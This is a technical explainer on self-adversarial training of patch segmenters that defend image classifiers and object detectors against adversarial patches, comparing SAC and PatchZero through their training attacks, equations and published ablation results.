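# Self-adversarial training of patch segmentation networks

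## Patches, patch segmenters and why a fixed training set is not enough

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker sets freely to make a computer-vision model fail. The model may be an image classifier, which gives the whole image one label, or an object detector, which draws a labelled box around each object it finds. One family of defenses puts a second network, called a patch segmenter, in front of this downstream model. The segmenter gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a patch, and the defense blanks out the suspicious pixels before the downstream model receives the image. An attacker who knows the segmenter can design a patch that it misses. Self-adversarial training is meant to prevent this. Throughout training, the defender keeps optimizing new patches against the segmenter's current weights and trains the segmenter to find them.

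### From faint noise to patches

Research on adversarial images started with changes too faint to see. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write this original form as $x+\delta$, where $x$ is a correctly classified image and the perturbation $\delta$ has a norm below some small bound $\varepsilon$. Every pixel may change, but only slightly. Such noise works in a digital file but often fails in the physical world, because the attacker's design must be printed and then captured by a camera, and both steps lose fine detail. Most physical attacks therefore drop the small bound and use patch-like textures. In a patch attack, as *Adversarial Pixel Masking* (Chiang, Chan and Wu, 2021) describes it, the attacker alters only one or a few small regions but can change the pixels there completely.

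People can see a patch, though they may take it for a sticker or a print on a shirt. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists physical attacks that include patches against image classifiers and against detectors of traffic signs, people and vehicles. Clothing is the most common form used against person detectors.

A small patch can greatly reduce a detector's accuracy. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) placed one patch of 100 by 100 pixels at a random spot in photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The mean average precision of an undefended detector fell from 49.0% to 14.4%.

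Mean average precision (mAP) is the usual accuracy score for object detectors. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a true box enough. Liu and colleagues require an intersection over union of at least 0.5, meaning the area the two boxes share is at least half the area they cover together. To score one class, the evaluator ranks the predicted boxes by confidence and goes down the list, recording precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far). The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision for that class, and mAP is the mean over all classes.

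A patch can also disturb predictions for objects elsewhere in the image, because detectors use an object's surroundings as evidence about it. This is the main reason to remove the patch before the detector processes the image.

### Detect and remove

A detect-and-remove pipeline runs in a fixed order. The image enters the segmenter, which outputs a map of probabilities with one value per pixel. A threshold, usually 0.5, turns the map into a binary patch mask $\hat M$, with 1 for each pixel to remove and 0 for each pixel to keep. The pipeline then multiplies the image by the complement of the mask,

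$$\hat x = x \odot (1-\hat M),$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and hands $\hat x$ to the downstream model, whose weights stay as they were. In Liu and colleagues' system, SAC, the removed region turns black. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *PatchZero*, fill it with the average pixel value of the dataset instead.

Xu and colleagues measured how much accuracy a perfect segmenter could recover on ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, with patches that cover 2% of the picture. The attack reduced a classifier's accuracy from 81.62% to 14.35%, and supplying the true mask restored it to 81.42%. Recovery therefore depends almost entirely on the quality of the mask, which can miss part of the patch or remove pixels that belong to no patch (false masking).

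The segmenter learns from images in which the defender has placed the patch and so knows the true mask $M$. The usual training loss is pixelwise binary cross-entropy,

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{BCE}}(\hat M,M)=-\sum_{i,j}\bigl(M_{ij}\log \hat M_{ij}+(1-M_{ij})\log(1-\hat M_{ij})\bigr),$$

where $\hat M_{ij}$ is here the predicted probability before thresholding. A patch pixel to which the segmenter gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss. At probability 0.1 the same pixel adds 2.3, so confident mistakes dominate the sum.

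### How an attacker optimizes a patch

Liu and colleagues describe the attack with a patch-applying function $A(x,l,P)$, which returns the image $x$ with the patch $P$ at location $l$. The attacker looks for the patch that maximizes the loss $\mathcal L$ of the downstream model $h$ on the true labels $y$. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues introduced for whole-image perturbations. It repeats one update:

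$$P^{t+1}=\Pi\bigl(P^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{P^t}\mathcal L(h(A(x,l,P^t)),y))\bigr).$$

The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises for each pixel value in the patch. PGD keeps only the sign of that gradient and moves every value by the same small step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then clips values that have left the allowed range, which is usually the full scale from black to white in a patch attack but a narrow band around the original pixel in a whole-image attack. A patch attack also changes only the pixels inside the patch. Liu and colleagues take 200 steps of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a pixel value could cross the full range twice.

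This formula does not include the segmenter, so an attacker who uses it unchanged is running a downstream-only attack. An adaptive attacker knows the defense, including the segmenter's weights, and differentiates through the whole pipeline of segmenter, mask and downstream model.

The threshold complicates that because its output jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point and is flat everywhere else, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Attackers therefore use a surrogate gradient, which replaces the threshold with a smooth function in the backward pass only. The forward pass keeps the true threshold, so the attack still runs against the actual defense. Athalye and colleagues proposed this general method and called it backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Xu and colleagues replace the threshold with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that resembles a softened step. Liu and colleagues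 use a straight-through estimator, which passes the gradient back as if the threshold had left its input unchanged. Xu and colleagues believe that the straight-through version gives a weaker attack, but they had no code for SAC and did not compare the two. A poor surrogate can make a defense look stronger than it is. Chiang and colleagues avoid the problem in their own system, APM, by multiplying the image by the segmenter's unthresholded output.

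### What a stored set of patches leaves out

The straightforward way to train a segmenter is to collect the patches first. Liu and colleagues began this way. They attacked the undefended detector, stored 55,000 of the resulting images, and trained a U-Net (a common architecture for labelling pixels) on 50,000 of them. *Adversarial YOLO* (2021), a defense that adds "patch" as an extra class to a person detector, used a much smaller set of 200 patches, 160 for training and 40 for testing. These came from 20 attacks, ten patches from each, all made with the same attack method.

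Stored patches of this kind were optimized only to damage a downstream model, not to be hard to segment. They tend to be high-contrast textures, and Xu and colleagues explicitly rely on the difference between such textures and natural images. A segmenter can learn these textures and score very well on held-out patches from the same store. An adaptive attacker also optimizes the patch to evade the segmenter. If a less conspicuous pattern also fools the downstream model, the attacker's search can now find it, and the store holds few or no examples of such patterns. Chiang and colleagues report that smooth, low-frequency patches are possible. In Liu and colleagues' ablation on COCO, the detector's mAP under adaptive attack was 18.7% when the segmenter was trained only on stored patches and 40.5% after self-adversarial training.

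*I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (2024), which presents a rival defense, raises the related but separate objection that models trained on pre-generated patches may do poorly on unseen patches. A larger and more varied set of training patches might solve that problem, but it would not address the threat from an adaptive attacker, who makes the patch after the segmenter's weights are final. The objection applies only partly to self-adversarial training, because the patches keep changing as the segmenter does.

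### Training as a contest

The general remedy is adversarial training, which Chiang and colleagues write as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Bigl(\max_{p\in T}\ \mathcal L(f(x+p;\theta),y)\Bigr).$$

Here $f$ is the model under training, $\theta$ its weights, and $T$ the set of changes that the defender assumes an attacker can make. For a patch, $x+p$ means that $p$ replaces the pixels it covers. The inner maximization finds the worst change for the current weights, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on it. The search then starts again, because the old worst case may be harmless to the new weights. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice defenders approximate it with a few dozen or a few hundred PGD steps, and the model trains against whatever changes those steps find.

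One could instead adversarially train the object detector itself, without a segmenter. When Liu and colleagues tried this on COCO, clean mAP dropped from 49.0% to 40.2%, while mAP under the 100-by-100 patch rose only from 14.4% to 18.6%. They concede that longer training or better settings might have helped, but testing this would have taken too much computation. Chiang and colleagues saw a much smaller drop on clean images with another detector, from 52.3 to 51.6, so the size of the drop depends on the set-up. Adversarially training the segmenter leaves the detector's weights unchanged, so performance on clean images can fall only through false masking.

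### The precedent: detectors of whole-image attacks

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues met the same difficulty with faint perturbations four years before the patch work, in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017). They attached a small detector network to an image classifier and trained the detector to tell clean inputs from adversarial ones. It worked well on CIFAR10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, against attacks that did not take it into account. For every attack that pushed the classifier below 30% accuracy, the detector was right more than 80% of the time on an even mix of clean and adversarial images, where guessing gives 50%.

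They then built what they called a dynamic adversary. It maximizes a weighted sum of two losses,

$$(1-\sigma)\,J_{\mathrm{cls}}(x,y)+\sigma\,J_{\mathrm{det}}(x,1),$$

where the first term is the classifier's error and the second is the detector's error on an input that it ought to flag. The weight $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much effort goes into evasion. With $\sigma$ at 0.3 or 0.4, the detector trained on precomputed examples fell close to chance while the classifier stayed below 30% accuracy. So Metzen and colleagues stopped precomputing. For each mini-batch they generated adversarial examples against the detector's current weights, altered each image with probability one half, and drew $\sigma$ at random each time. They had feared that attacker and detector would chase each other in circles, with the detector forgetting old attacks as it learned new ones, but training converged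 stably. The resulting detector kept an accuracy above 70% for every value of $\sigma$.

That result is encouraging, but the test was narrow. It used the same kind of attack as the training, on one dataset of very small images, and allowed each pixel to change by at most 1 on a scale of 255.

Later that year, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, bypassed ten detection methods, including Metzen and colleagues'. Their reimplementation of that detector caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade it, the detector caught 81% of adversarial images and raised false alarms on 28% of clean ones. For the adaptive attack, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and detector into one function with an eleventh class, "adversarial", and searched for images that the function would assign to a wrong ordinary class. This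 defeated the detector completely. The attack needed 34% more distortion on average, but the altered images still looked the same as the originals.

Carlini and Wagner trained the detector on a fixed set of examples and report no test of the version trained against a dynamic adversary. Their result confirms that a fixed training set is weak, but leaves open how much a dynamic adversary helps.

One of the ten methods Carlini and Wagner tested flags an image when random changes to the network make its predictions disagree. It still caught 60% of the adversarial images from the first adaptive attack. After they rewrote the attack's loss function, the attack succeeded 98% of the time against the same defense. A defense's good score under adaptive attack may therefore reflect a badly chosen attack loss.

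### One name, two techniques

"Self-adversarial training" also has an older meaning that involves neither a patch nor a segmenter. *YOLOv4* (2020), which describes a fast object detector, uses the term for a two-stage form of data augmentation that gives the detector harder training images. In the first stage, the network's weights stay fixed and the image is changed until the network no longer detects the object in it. In the second, the network trains on the altered image in the normal way.

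*Self-Adversarial Training incorporating Forgery Attention for Image Forgery Localization* (2021) combines the two senses in training a network that marks the tampered parts of a photograph. It cites YOLOv4 for the technique, but it generates new adversarial images from the network's latest weights at every iteration, to improve robustness as well as to provide extra data. For patch segmenters, the name comes from Liu and colleagues. PatchZero and APM also train a segmenter on patches re-optimized against its current weights, although their developers just call this adversarial training.

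The three systems differ in their training attack (the patch optimization that runs inside the training loop), especially in the loss it maximizes. SAC's attack maximizes the segmenter's own error, measured as the cross-entropy between the predicted and true masks, and does not use the downstream model. PatchZero attacks the whole pipeline by passing gradients from the downstream model back through the segmenter to the patch, but still trains the segmenter on the true masks. APM also attacks the whole pipeline but uses no mask labels. Its only training signal is the object detector's loss, which the attack maximizes and the segmenter is trained to minimize.

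## Segment and Complete: attacking the segmenter's own loss

Segment and Complete (SAC) puts a U-Net and a geometric rule in front of an object detector. The U-Net marks suspicious pixels, and the rule extends the marked area to a full square. Only the U-Net has trainable weights. Liu and colleagues train it first on stored patches and then, in the self-adversarial stage, on patches that they keep re-optimizing against it. They also measured the detector's accuracy after adding each part, which shows directly how much the self-adversarial stage contributes.

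### Starting from stored patches

The first stage is ordinary supervised learning on the stored images. Liu and colleagues made one set for COCO and another for xView, a large public collection of overhead images. They attacked Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions likely to hold an object and then classifies each one. Every stored patch was 100 by 100 pixels.

Write $PS_\theta(x)$ for the map of patch probabilities that the segmenter with weights $\theta$ produces for an image $x$. The first stage then solves

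$$\min_\theta \sum_{x_{\mathrm{adv}}\in\mathcal X_{\mathrm{adv}}}\mathcal L_{\mathrm{BCE}}\bigl(PS_\theta(x_{\mathrm{adv}}),M\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal X_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the stored set and $M$ is the true mask of each image. Liu and colleagues crop every image to a square, resize it to 500 by 500 pixels and go through the set five times. With a probability of 30% they swap an attacked image for its clean original, whose true mask is empty, so the network also learns from pictures in which it should mark nothing.

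### One epoch against the segmenter's own errors

The second stage starts from the weights that the first one produced. For a clean image $x$, the training program picks a random location $l$. That choice also fixes the true mask $M$, which is 1 inside the square at $l$ and 0 everywhere else. The program then holds the weights still and looks for the patch that the segmenter labels worst:

$$\hat P(x,l)=\underset{\|P\|_\infty\le\epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \mathcal L_{\mathrm{BCE}}\bigl(PS_\theta(A(x,l,P)),M\bigr).$$

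As before, $A(x,l,P)$ is the image with the patch in place. Liu and colleagues set $\epsilon=1$ on a scale from 0 to 1, so the attack can give every pixel in the square any color. The attack uses the same PGD procedure that produced the stored patches, with 200 steps of size 0.01, but each step follows the gradient of the segmenter's cross-entropy instead of the detector's loss.

Once the search ends, the program holds the patch still and updates the weights to reduce a weighted sum of two losses:

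$$\min_\theta\Bigl[\lambda\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{BCE}}\bigl(PS_\theta(x),\mathbf 0\bigr)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D,\,l\sim\mathcal T}\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{BCE}}\bigl(PS_\theta(A(x,l,\hat P(x,l))),M\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of training images, $\mathcal T$ is the set of allowed locations, and $\mathbf 0$ is the empty mask of a clean image. With $\lambda=0.3$, clean images carry 30% of the weight in the loss and attacked images 70%. Patches for the next images are optimized against the segmenter's updated weights, and this repeats for one epoch (one pass through the training images).

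The cross-entropy is computed on the segmenter's probabilities, before a threshold turns them into a binary mask. Every operation between the patch and the loss is therefore differentiable, or nearly so, and the training attack doesn't need the surrogate gradient that an attack on the finished defense needs to get past the threshold.

The cross-entropy adds up errors over the whole image, so a patch can raise it in two ways. It can make the segmenter give the patch's own pixels a low probability of being part of a patch. It can also cause false alarms nearby, since a U-Net's output at one pixel depends on the pixels around it. Both errors would help a real attacker, because a missed patch reaches the detector intact and a false alarm can blank out a real object.

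Training on segmentation errors should also help against an attacker who targets only the detector, because the defense removes any patch that is segmented exactly before the detector processes it. To do more harm than covering part of the scene, the patch has to cause some segmentation error, and the training attack searches for the largest such errors. In terms of Metzen and colleagues' weighted loss, SAC fixes $\sigma$ at 1, which leaves out damage to the downstream model.

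The drawback of ignoring damage is that some of the worst patches for the segmenter are harmless. In an extreme case, the patch reproduces the pixels already at location $l$. The constraint allows this, and the resulting image is identical to the clean one. A good segmenter will mark nothing in it and so incur a large loss, because $M$ still labels the square as a patch. No segmenter can satisfy both terms of the training objective on that image, since the clean term penalizes marking ordinary scenery. In practice, 200 gradient steps are unlikely to rebuild the original picture, and they probably leave many other natural-looking patterns unexplored too. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) found that naturalistic patches made with an image generator got past SAC, possibly because SAC had trained on noise-like patches.

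### Training without object labels or a detector

Attacking a detector requires the detector and the correct boxes and classes for every object in the image. The second stage of SAC uses neither, because its loss depends only on the segmenter's output and $M$, which is determined by the chosen location. Unlabelled photographs would therefore be enough. Leaving out the detector also reduces the computation in each PGD step, since Liu and colleagues' U-Net is much smaller than Faster R-CNN.

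The stored patches used in the first stage came from attacks on Faster R-CNN that used object labels, so only the self-adversarial stage is independent of the detector. Liu and colleagues did not test whether that stage would work from random initial weights.

If the segmenter has learned to recognize patches in general, it should also protect a detector that played no part in its training. Liu and colleagues tested this by putting their COCO-trained segmenter, unchanged, in front of SSD, a detector that predicts all its boxes in a single pass. With 100-by-100 patches from a PGD attack, mAP was 11.4% without the defense and 38.8% with it, against 44.5% for undefended SSD on clean images. SAC therefore kept 87% of SSD's clean score, compared with 90% of Faster R-CNN's.

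Results were similar for two other attack methods. Under DPatch, an earlier patch attack designed for detectors, mAP rose from 16.9% to 39.1%. Under MIM, a variant of PGD that accumulates momentum across steps, it rose from 10.4% to 38.5%.

These figures support the claim that the segmenter does not need to be retrained for each new detector. They do not show how much the self-adversarial stage contributed, because Liu and colleagues tested SSD only with the complete defense, including shape completion. A segmenter trained only on stored patches might also have transferred to some extent.

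### What shape completion guarantees

Even after self-adversarial training, an attacker can make the segmenter miss part of a patch. *RADAP* (2023), which defends face recognition with its own U-Net patch segmenter, similarly reports that the defense is critically vulnerable to adaptive attacks when it relies on the segmenter alone.

SAC responds with shape completion, which assumes that the patch is a square and that its side length $s$ is on a known list. For each possible square, the algorithm counts the pixels on which the segmenter's mask $\hat M_{PS}$ and that square disagree. This count is the Hamming distance $d_H$. It includes patch pixels that the segmenter missed and pixels that it marked anywhere outside the square. If the count is at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the square's area, the algorithm masks the entire square. The completed mask is the union of all squares that pass:

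$$\hat M_{SC}=\bigcup_{s\in S}\ \bigcup_{(i,j)}\Bigl\{M^{s,(i,j)}:\ \frac{d_H(\hat M_{PS},M^{s,(i,j)})}{s^2}\le\gamma\Bigr\},$$

where $S$ is the list of sizes and $M^{s,(i,j)}$ is the square of side $s$ with its upper left corner at $(i,j)$. The guarantee follows directly. If the true patch is one of these squares and the segmenter's errors amount to at most $\gamma s^2$ pixels, the true square passes the test and the completed mask covers it.

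If the segmenter finds the left 60 columns of a 100 by 100 pixel patch and makes no other mistakes, it misses 4,000 of the 10,000 pixels, so the true square passes when $\gamma=0.4$. Squares up to 40 pixels further left also pass, because they contain the same 60 columns. The segmenter's output doesn't show which square is the patch, so the algorithm masks them all, an area 140 pixels wide and 100 high. This covers the whole patch but also masks 4,000 clean pixels.

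The guarantee depends on the segmenter, and nothing bounds how many errors an attacker can cause it to make. SAC is therefore not a certified defense, which would require a proof that no allowed patch can succeed. The rule for choosing $\gamma$ weakens the guarantee slightly more. SAC starts with a low value and raises it only until some square passes, so it can stop at a wrong square before it reaches the true one.

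Training and completion depend on each other. Self-adversarial training is meant to keep the segmenter's errors small under attack, and completion can repair the remaining errors only if they are small enough.

The main tests suit completion well because Liu and colleagues used square patches, and every size they tested was on the list. For circles, triangles and other shapes with the same number of pixels, they took the union of the segmenter's mask and the completed one, and the defense still gave the detector most of its protection.

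### How much each part adds

Liu and colleagues evaluated 1,000 test images from each dataset, with one patch at a random place in each image. They attacked every version of the defense adaptively, maximizing the detector's loss through all the components in that version. For the complete system, they compared three ways of passing gradients through shape completion on 200 xView images. They kept the simplest, which applies straight-through estimators to the thresholds but not to the search over $\gamma$, because the other two usually did less damage.

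The table gives mAP in percent under these attacks, for patches of three sizes on each dataset.

| Version of the defense | COCO, 75×75 | COCO, 100×100 | COCO, 125×125 | xView, 50×50 | xView, 75×75 | xView, 100×100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 19.8 | 14.4 | 9.9 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| Segmenter, stored patches only | 23.3 | 18.7 | 13.1 | 16.8 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| After self-adversarial training | 41.5 | 40.5 | 36.6 | 20.6 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
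| With shape completion as well | 43.6 | 44.0 | 39.2 | 24.4 | 23.0 | 22.1 |

On COCO, self-adversarial training produces most of the gain over the undefended score. With 100-by-100 patches, the segmenter trained on stored patches adds 4.3 points, self-adversarial training adds another 21.8, almost three quarters of the total gain, and completion adds 3.5. At the other two patch sizes, self-adversarial training adds 18.2 and 23.5 points, and completion adds at most 2.6.

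On xView the gains are more even. At the largest patch size, 100 by 100 pixels, stored patches add 5.8 points, self-adversarial training 4.3 and completion 6.7. Self-adversarial training adds about 4 points at every patch size. Completion adds about the same at the smallest size (3.8 points) but more at the middle size (5.4) and the largest.

Comparing the two segmenter-only versions also suggests that the COCO gain from self-adversarial training is solid. Neither version includes completion, so an attacker has to get past the same single threshold in both. The straight-through attack reduced mAP to 18.7% for the segmenter trained on stored patches, close to the undefended 14.4%, so it can find evasive patches. The same attack left the self-adversarially trained segmenter at 40.5%. Training may still have made the gradients less useful to this attack without removing the weakness, and only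 a different or longer attack could rule that out.

Liu and colleagues did not control for the extra training. The segmenter in the third row was trained for one more epoch than the one in the second, on images it had not necessarily seen. Liu and colleagues could have used that epoch to train on more stored patches, or on fresh patches optimized against the detector, which they mention but do not test. Extra training on ordinary patches seems unlikely to explain a gain of 21.8 points against an attacker who deliberately avoids making patches that look ordinary. It could more easily explain the gain of 4.3 points on xView.

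The reported spread does not settle this either, because it comes from three rounds of random patch placement and does not measure how much retraining the segmenter from a different starting point would change the scores. The spread is between 0.1 and 0.8 points for the three defended versions on both datasets, except in two of the results for complete SAC, where it is 0.9.

Knowledge of the defense helped the attacker surprisingly little against the complete system. On COCO with 100-by-100 patches, mAP was 45.0% under the downstream-only attack and 44.0% under the adaptive one. On xView, it was 23.2% and 22.1%. Simpler defenses lost far more. On COCO, mAP fell from 37.2% to 18.0% with JPEG compression, which blurs away fine detail in the patch, and from 38.1% to 17.5% with a smoothing filter. SAC's small drop could mean that it is hard to evade or that the adaptive attack was too weak. The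 training and test attacks also used the same number and size of steps, although they maximized different losses.

### Why completion adds more than training on xView

Liu and colleagues note that self-adversarial training helps more on COCO than on xView, but they do not explain the difference. Part of it comes from how much of the loss each step leaves for the next to recover. With 100-by-100 patches on COCO, the segmenter trained on stored patches leaves the detector 30.3 points below its clean score of 49.0%. Self-adversarial training recovers 72% of that loss, and completion then recovers 41% of the remaining 8.5 points. On xView, where the clean score is 27.2%, self-adversarial training recovers only 27% of a 16.1-point loss, and completion recovers 57% of the remaining 11.8 points.

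By this measure, completion is fairly effective on both datasets. It adds few points on COCO because the trained segmenter leaves it little to repair. Even a perfect mask would not restore the full clean score, since the patch covers part of the scene. The main thing to explain is why the training helps so much less on xView.

One possible reason is that training on xView was shorter. Both runs lasted one epoch, but the xView epoch took half as long on the same machines, which suggests that the segmenter processed far fewer attacked images. Liu and colleagues suggest longer self-adversarial training as a remedy when SAC misses a patch entirely. The images may also matter, because roofs, car parks and rows of containers seen from above form dense, high-contrast patterns that may be harder to distinguish from a patch. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

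Completion itself might also do better on xView, because Liu and colleagues tuned its settings on xView images and because black squares do more harm on COCO. The detector sometimes mistakes the squares in COCO images for a television, a traffic light or a suitcase, so masking a larger area can create new errors there while it removes the patch.

Some of completion's gain may come from making the attack harder to run. Completion adds two thresholds and a search over $\gamma$, and the attacker has only rough gradients for the thresholds and none for the search. The attack spreads noise across the whole square when completion is absent, but the noise becomes more structured when completion is present, which Liu and colleagues interpret as an attempt to fool the completion step. The attack therefore responds to completion to some degree, but this does not show that it has found the best patch.

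The order of the ablation also affects how much of the gain is attributed to each step. Liu and colleagues tested completion only after self-adversarial training, never with the segmenter trained on stored patches. The 6.7 points on xView are therefore what completion adds after the self-adversarial epoch. If they had added completion first, it might have done little, because the masks could have been too poor for it to repair. Self-adversarial training would then have been credited with making completion work. Alternatively, completion alone might have brought most of the gain, leaving self-adversarial training with even less than 4.3 points. Testing completion without self-adversarial training would have distinguished these cases.

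### The photographs of printed patches

Liu and colleagues also tested SAC on photographs of physical patches from the APRICOT dataset. According to *APRICOT* (2019), which introduced the dataset, twenty volunteers photographed printed patches in varied scenes and lighting, from different distances and angles. The patches are meant to make a detector report an object that is not there. Their designers chose ten COCO object classes as targets and optimized the patches against three detectors trained on COCO.

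APRICOT marks each patch only with a box, which is too coarse to train a segmenter. Liu and colleagues had three annotators outline the patches in all 1,011 photographs and published the result as APRICOT-Mask. They then trained a new segmenter on those outlines and tested the defense on 138 photographs of six patches that the segmenter had not seen in training. An attack counted as successful if the detector reported the patch's target class with a confidence above 0.30, in a box whose intersection over union with the patch was at least 0.10. SAC reduced the success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%. The best of the other defenses, which smooths regions with abrupt changes in brightness, reduced it to 5.07%.

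This is not evidence for self-adversarial training, because Liu and colleagues describe no attack on the segmenter during its training. They report training a larger U-Net for 100 epochs on random crops of 742 annotated photographs, with another 131 for validation. This resembles SAC's first training stage, with photographs in place of stored digital patches.

The improvement also amounts to only eight photographs. Out of 138, the number of successful attacks fell from 11 (7.97%) to 3 (2.17%). Even without a defense, the patches rarely worked on the Faster R-CNN model in this test, probably because their designers had optimized them against other detectors. The designers also hadn't optimized them to evade a segmenter, so the test involved no adaptive attack.

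## PatchZero: a warm start, then attacks through the whole pipeline

PatchZero has no shape completion to repair a bad mask, so its protection depends even more on the segmenter's training than SAC's does. Xu and colleagues use the same design for image classifiers, object detectors and video classifiers. They train the segmenter in two stages, first on patches that attack only the downstream model and then on patches that attack the segmenter and the downstream model together.

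### From probabilities to a repainted image

The segmenter is a PSPNet pre-trained on ImageNet, a common network for labelling pixels that combines evidence from small and large areas of the image. PatchZero marks every pixel whose patch probability exceeds 0.5, then dilates the marked area by a few pixels to cover border pixels that the segmenter sometimes misses. Unlike SAC's completion, dilation requires no assumptions about the patch's shape or size. It can't help when the segmenter misses a patch completely, because there is no marked area to enlarge.

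PatchZero then fills the marked area with the dataset's mean pixel value $\bar x$:

$$\hat x = x\odot(1-\hat M)+\bar x\odot\hat M.$$

Image normalization subtracts the mean, so the filled pixels become zeros, which gives the system its name.

### Why training does not begin with adaptive patches

An adaptive attacker needs to know how each patch value affects the downstream loss $\mathcal L$, including its effect on the mask. Write $g_k$ for the derivative of $\mathcal L$ with respect to value $k$ of the repainted image, and $\tilde M$ for the smooth function that replaces the thresholded mask in the backward pass. For a patch value $x_i$, the chain rule gives

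$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial x_i}=(1-\hat M_i)\,g_i+\sum_k g_k\,(\bar x_k-x_k)\,\frac{\partial\tilde M_k}{\partial x_i}.$$

The term before the plus sign is the direct effect of $x_i$ on the downstream model, and it can be nonzero only where the mask leaves the patch in place. The sum is the effect through the segmenter. Changing $x_i$ can change the mask, which determines whether the downstream model receives the original pixels or the mean color. If the mask covers the whole patch, the first term is zero and the attacker can use only the sum.

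With an untrained segmenter, both routes are unreliable. The mask covers pixels more or less at random, which closes the direct route for parts of the patch. The segmenter does not yet respond to patches, so the mask's derivatives push the patch in directions that have little to do with evasion. Xu and colleagues call these gradients random and misleading. PGD can worsen the problem because it keeps only the sign of the total gradient. A large meaningless contribution can outweigh a small useful one, and the patch value then moves a full step the wrong way. The resulting patches may neither harm the downstream model nor evade a competent segmenter, so they make poor training material.

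### The two stages

Stage 1 avoids the problem by using downstream-only attacks. Their patches do not depend on the segmenter's weights, so this stage resembles SAC's training on stored patches. Xu and colleagues place the patches at random locations, vary their size, and mix attacked and clean images in equal numbers. The segmenter learns from the true masks, with a cross-entropy loss and two auxiliary terms from PSPNet's original design.

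Stage 2 begins when the segmenter starts to converge on those images. At every training step, the program attacks the complete pipeline, using the segmenter's latest weights, and then updates the segmenter to mark the new patches. To pass gradients through the threshold, the attack uses BPDA with a sigmoid as the surrogate.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced BPDA in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They found that keeping the true operation in the forward pass matters. When they used the smooth replacement in both the forward and backward passes, their attacks on two other defenses became either completely ineffective or many times weaker. They also warned that BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary gradient attack because each step is slightly wrong. SAC's training attack avoids this problem because it needs no surrogate gradient.

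PatchZero's training also differs from the usual min-max problem, in which the attacker maximizes the same loss that the defender minimizes. Here the attack maximizes the downstream model's loss, while the segmenter minimizes its own loss on the mask. One advantage is that the attack isn't optimized toward patches that are hard to segment but harmless, as SAC's attack may be. Another is that the mask loss penalizes every missed pixel, even in images that the downstream model still classifies correctly. The drawback is that the mask loss doesn't account for how much damage a missed pixel does.

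Xu and colleagues note that training might not settle down, because the attacker and the segmenter optimize different things, and that one might expect the attacker always to win by moving last. They observed that adaptive patches start out like downstream-only ones and gradually change. The adaptive patches looked more colorful and granular on image classifiers and more structured on object detectors. Xu and colleagues report that the segmenter kept up with these changes, much as Metzen and colleagues had found with faint perturbations.

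The change in appearance is a little surprising, since a smoother patch might seem more likely to evade a texture-sensitive segmenter. Fine-grained patterns may hide the patch better. The attack may also have stayed near its starting point and missed smoother solutions.

### Scores under attack

Xu and colleagues tested PatchZero on ImageNet, RESISC-45 (aerial and satellite images in 45 scene classes), PASCAL VOC (photographs with 20 kinds of object to detect) and UCF101 (short videos of 101 human actions). The attacks included PGD, AutoPGD (a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size) and the Carlini-Wagner attack (a separate optimization method). Most attacks ran for 100 steps, but those on videos ran for 20.

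The table gives accuracy in percent, except for PASCAL VOC, where it gives mAP at an overlap of 0.5. A dash marks a missing result. The true-mask column gives the ground-truth mask baseline, which is what a perfect segmenter would achieve.

| Dataset, patch size and attack | Undefended | True mask | PatchZero, downstream-only attack | PatchZero, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2%, PGD | 14.35 | 81.42 | 75.60 | 55.46 |
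| ImageNet, 2%, AutoPGD | 9.40 | 81.34 | 76.80 | 70.02 |
| ImageNet, 2%, Carlini-Wagner | 49.57 | 81.37 | 74.24 | – |
| RESISC-45, 9%, PGD | 3.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 81.2 |
| RESISC-45, 9%, AutoPGD | 1.7 | 87.2 | 85.0 | 76.4 |
| PASCAL VOC, 120×120 pixels, PGD | 10.9 | 68.8 | 66.1 | 60.0 |
| UCF101, 5%, PGD | 8.42 | 91.58 | – | 81.68 |
| UCF101, 10%, PGD | 3.96 | 93.07 | – | 82.67 |
| UCF101, 5%, AutoPGD | 18.81 | 91.58 | – | 73.27 |
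| UCF101, 10%, AutoPGD | 0.00 | 93.07 | – | 76.24 |

PatchZero clearly helps in every test. Under the adaptive PGD attack on ImageNet, it recovers 61% of the accuracy that a perfect mask would restore, compared with 91% under the downstream-only attack. In the other adaptive tests it recovers between 75% and 92%. Knowing the segmenter lets the PGD attacker lower accuracy by another 20 points on ImageNet, compared with one point against complete SAC on COCO. The datasets, tasks and attacks all differ, so this comparison doesn't show which segmenter is harder to evade. PatchZero's larger drop could mean that its developers ran a more effective adaptive attack.

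PGD is the stronger adaptive attack on ImageNet, and AutoPGD is stronger on RESISC-45. A real attacker could run both and keep the better patch, so the lower score on each dataset is more relevant. Choosing the better patch separately for each image would lower that score further.

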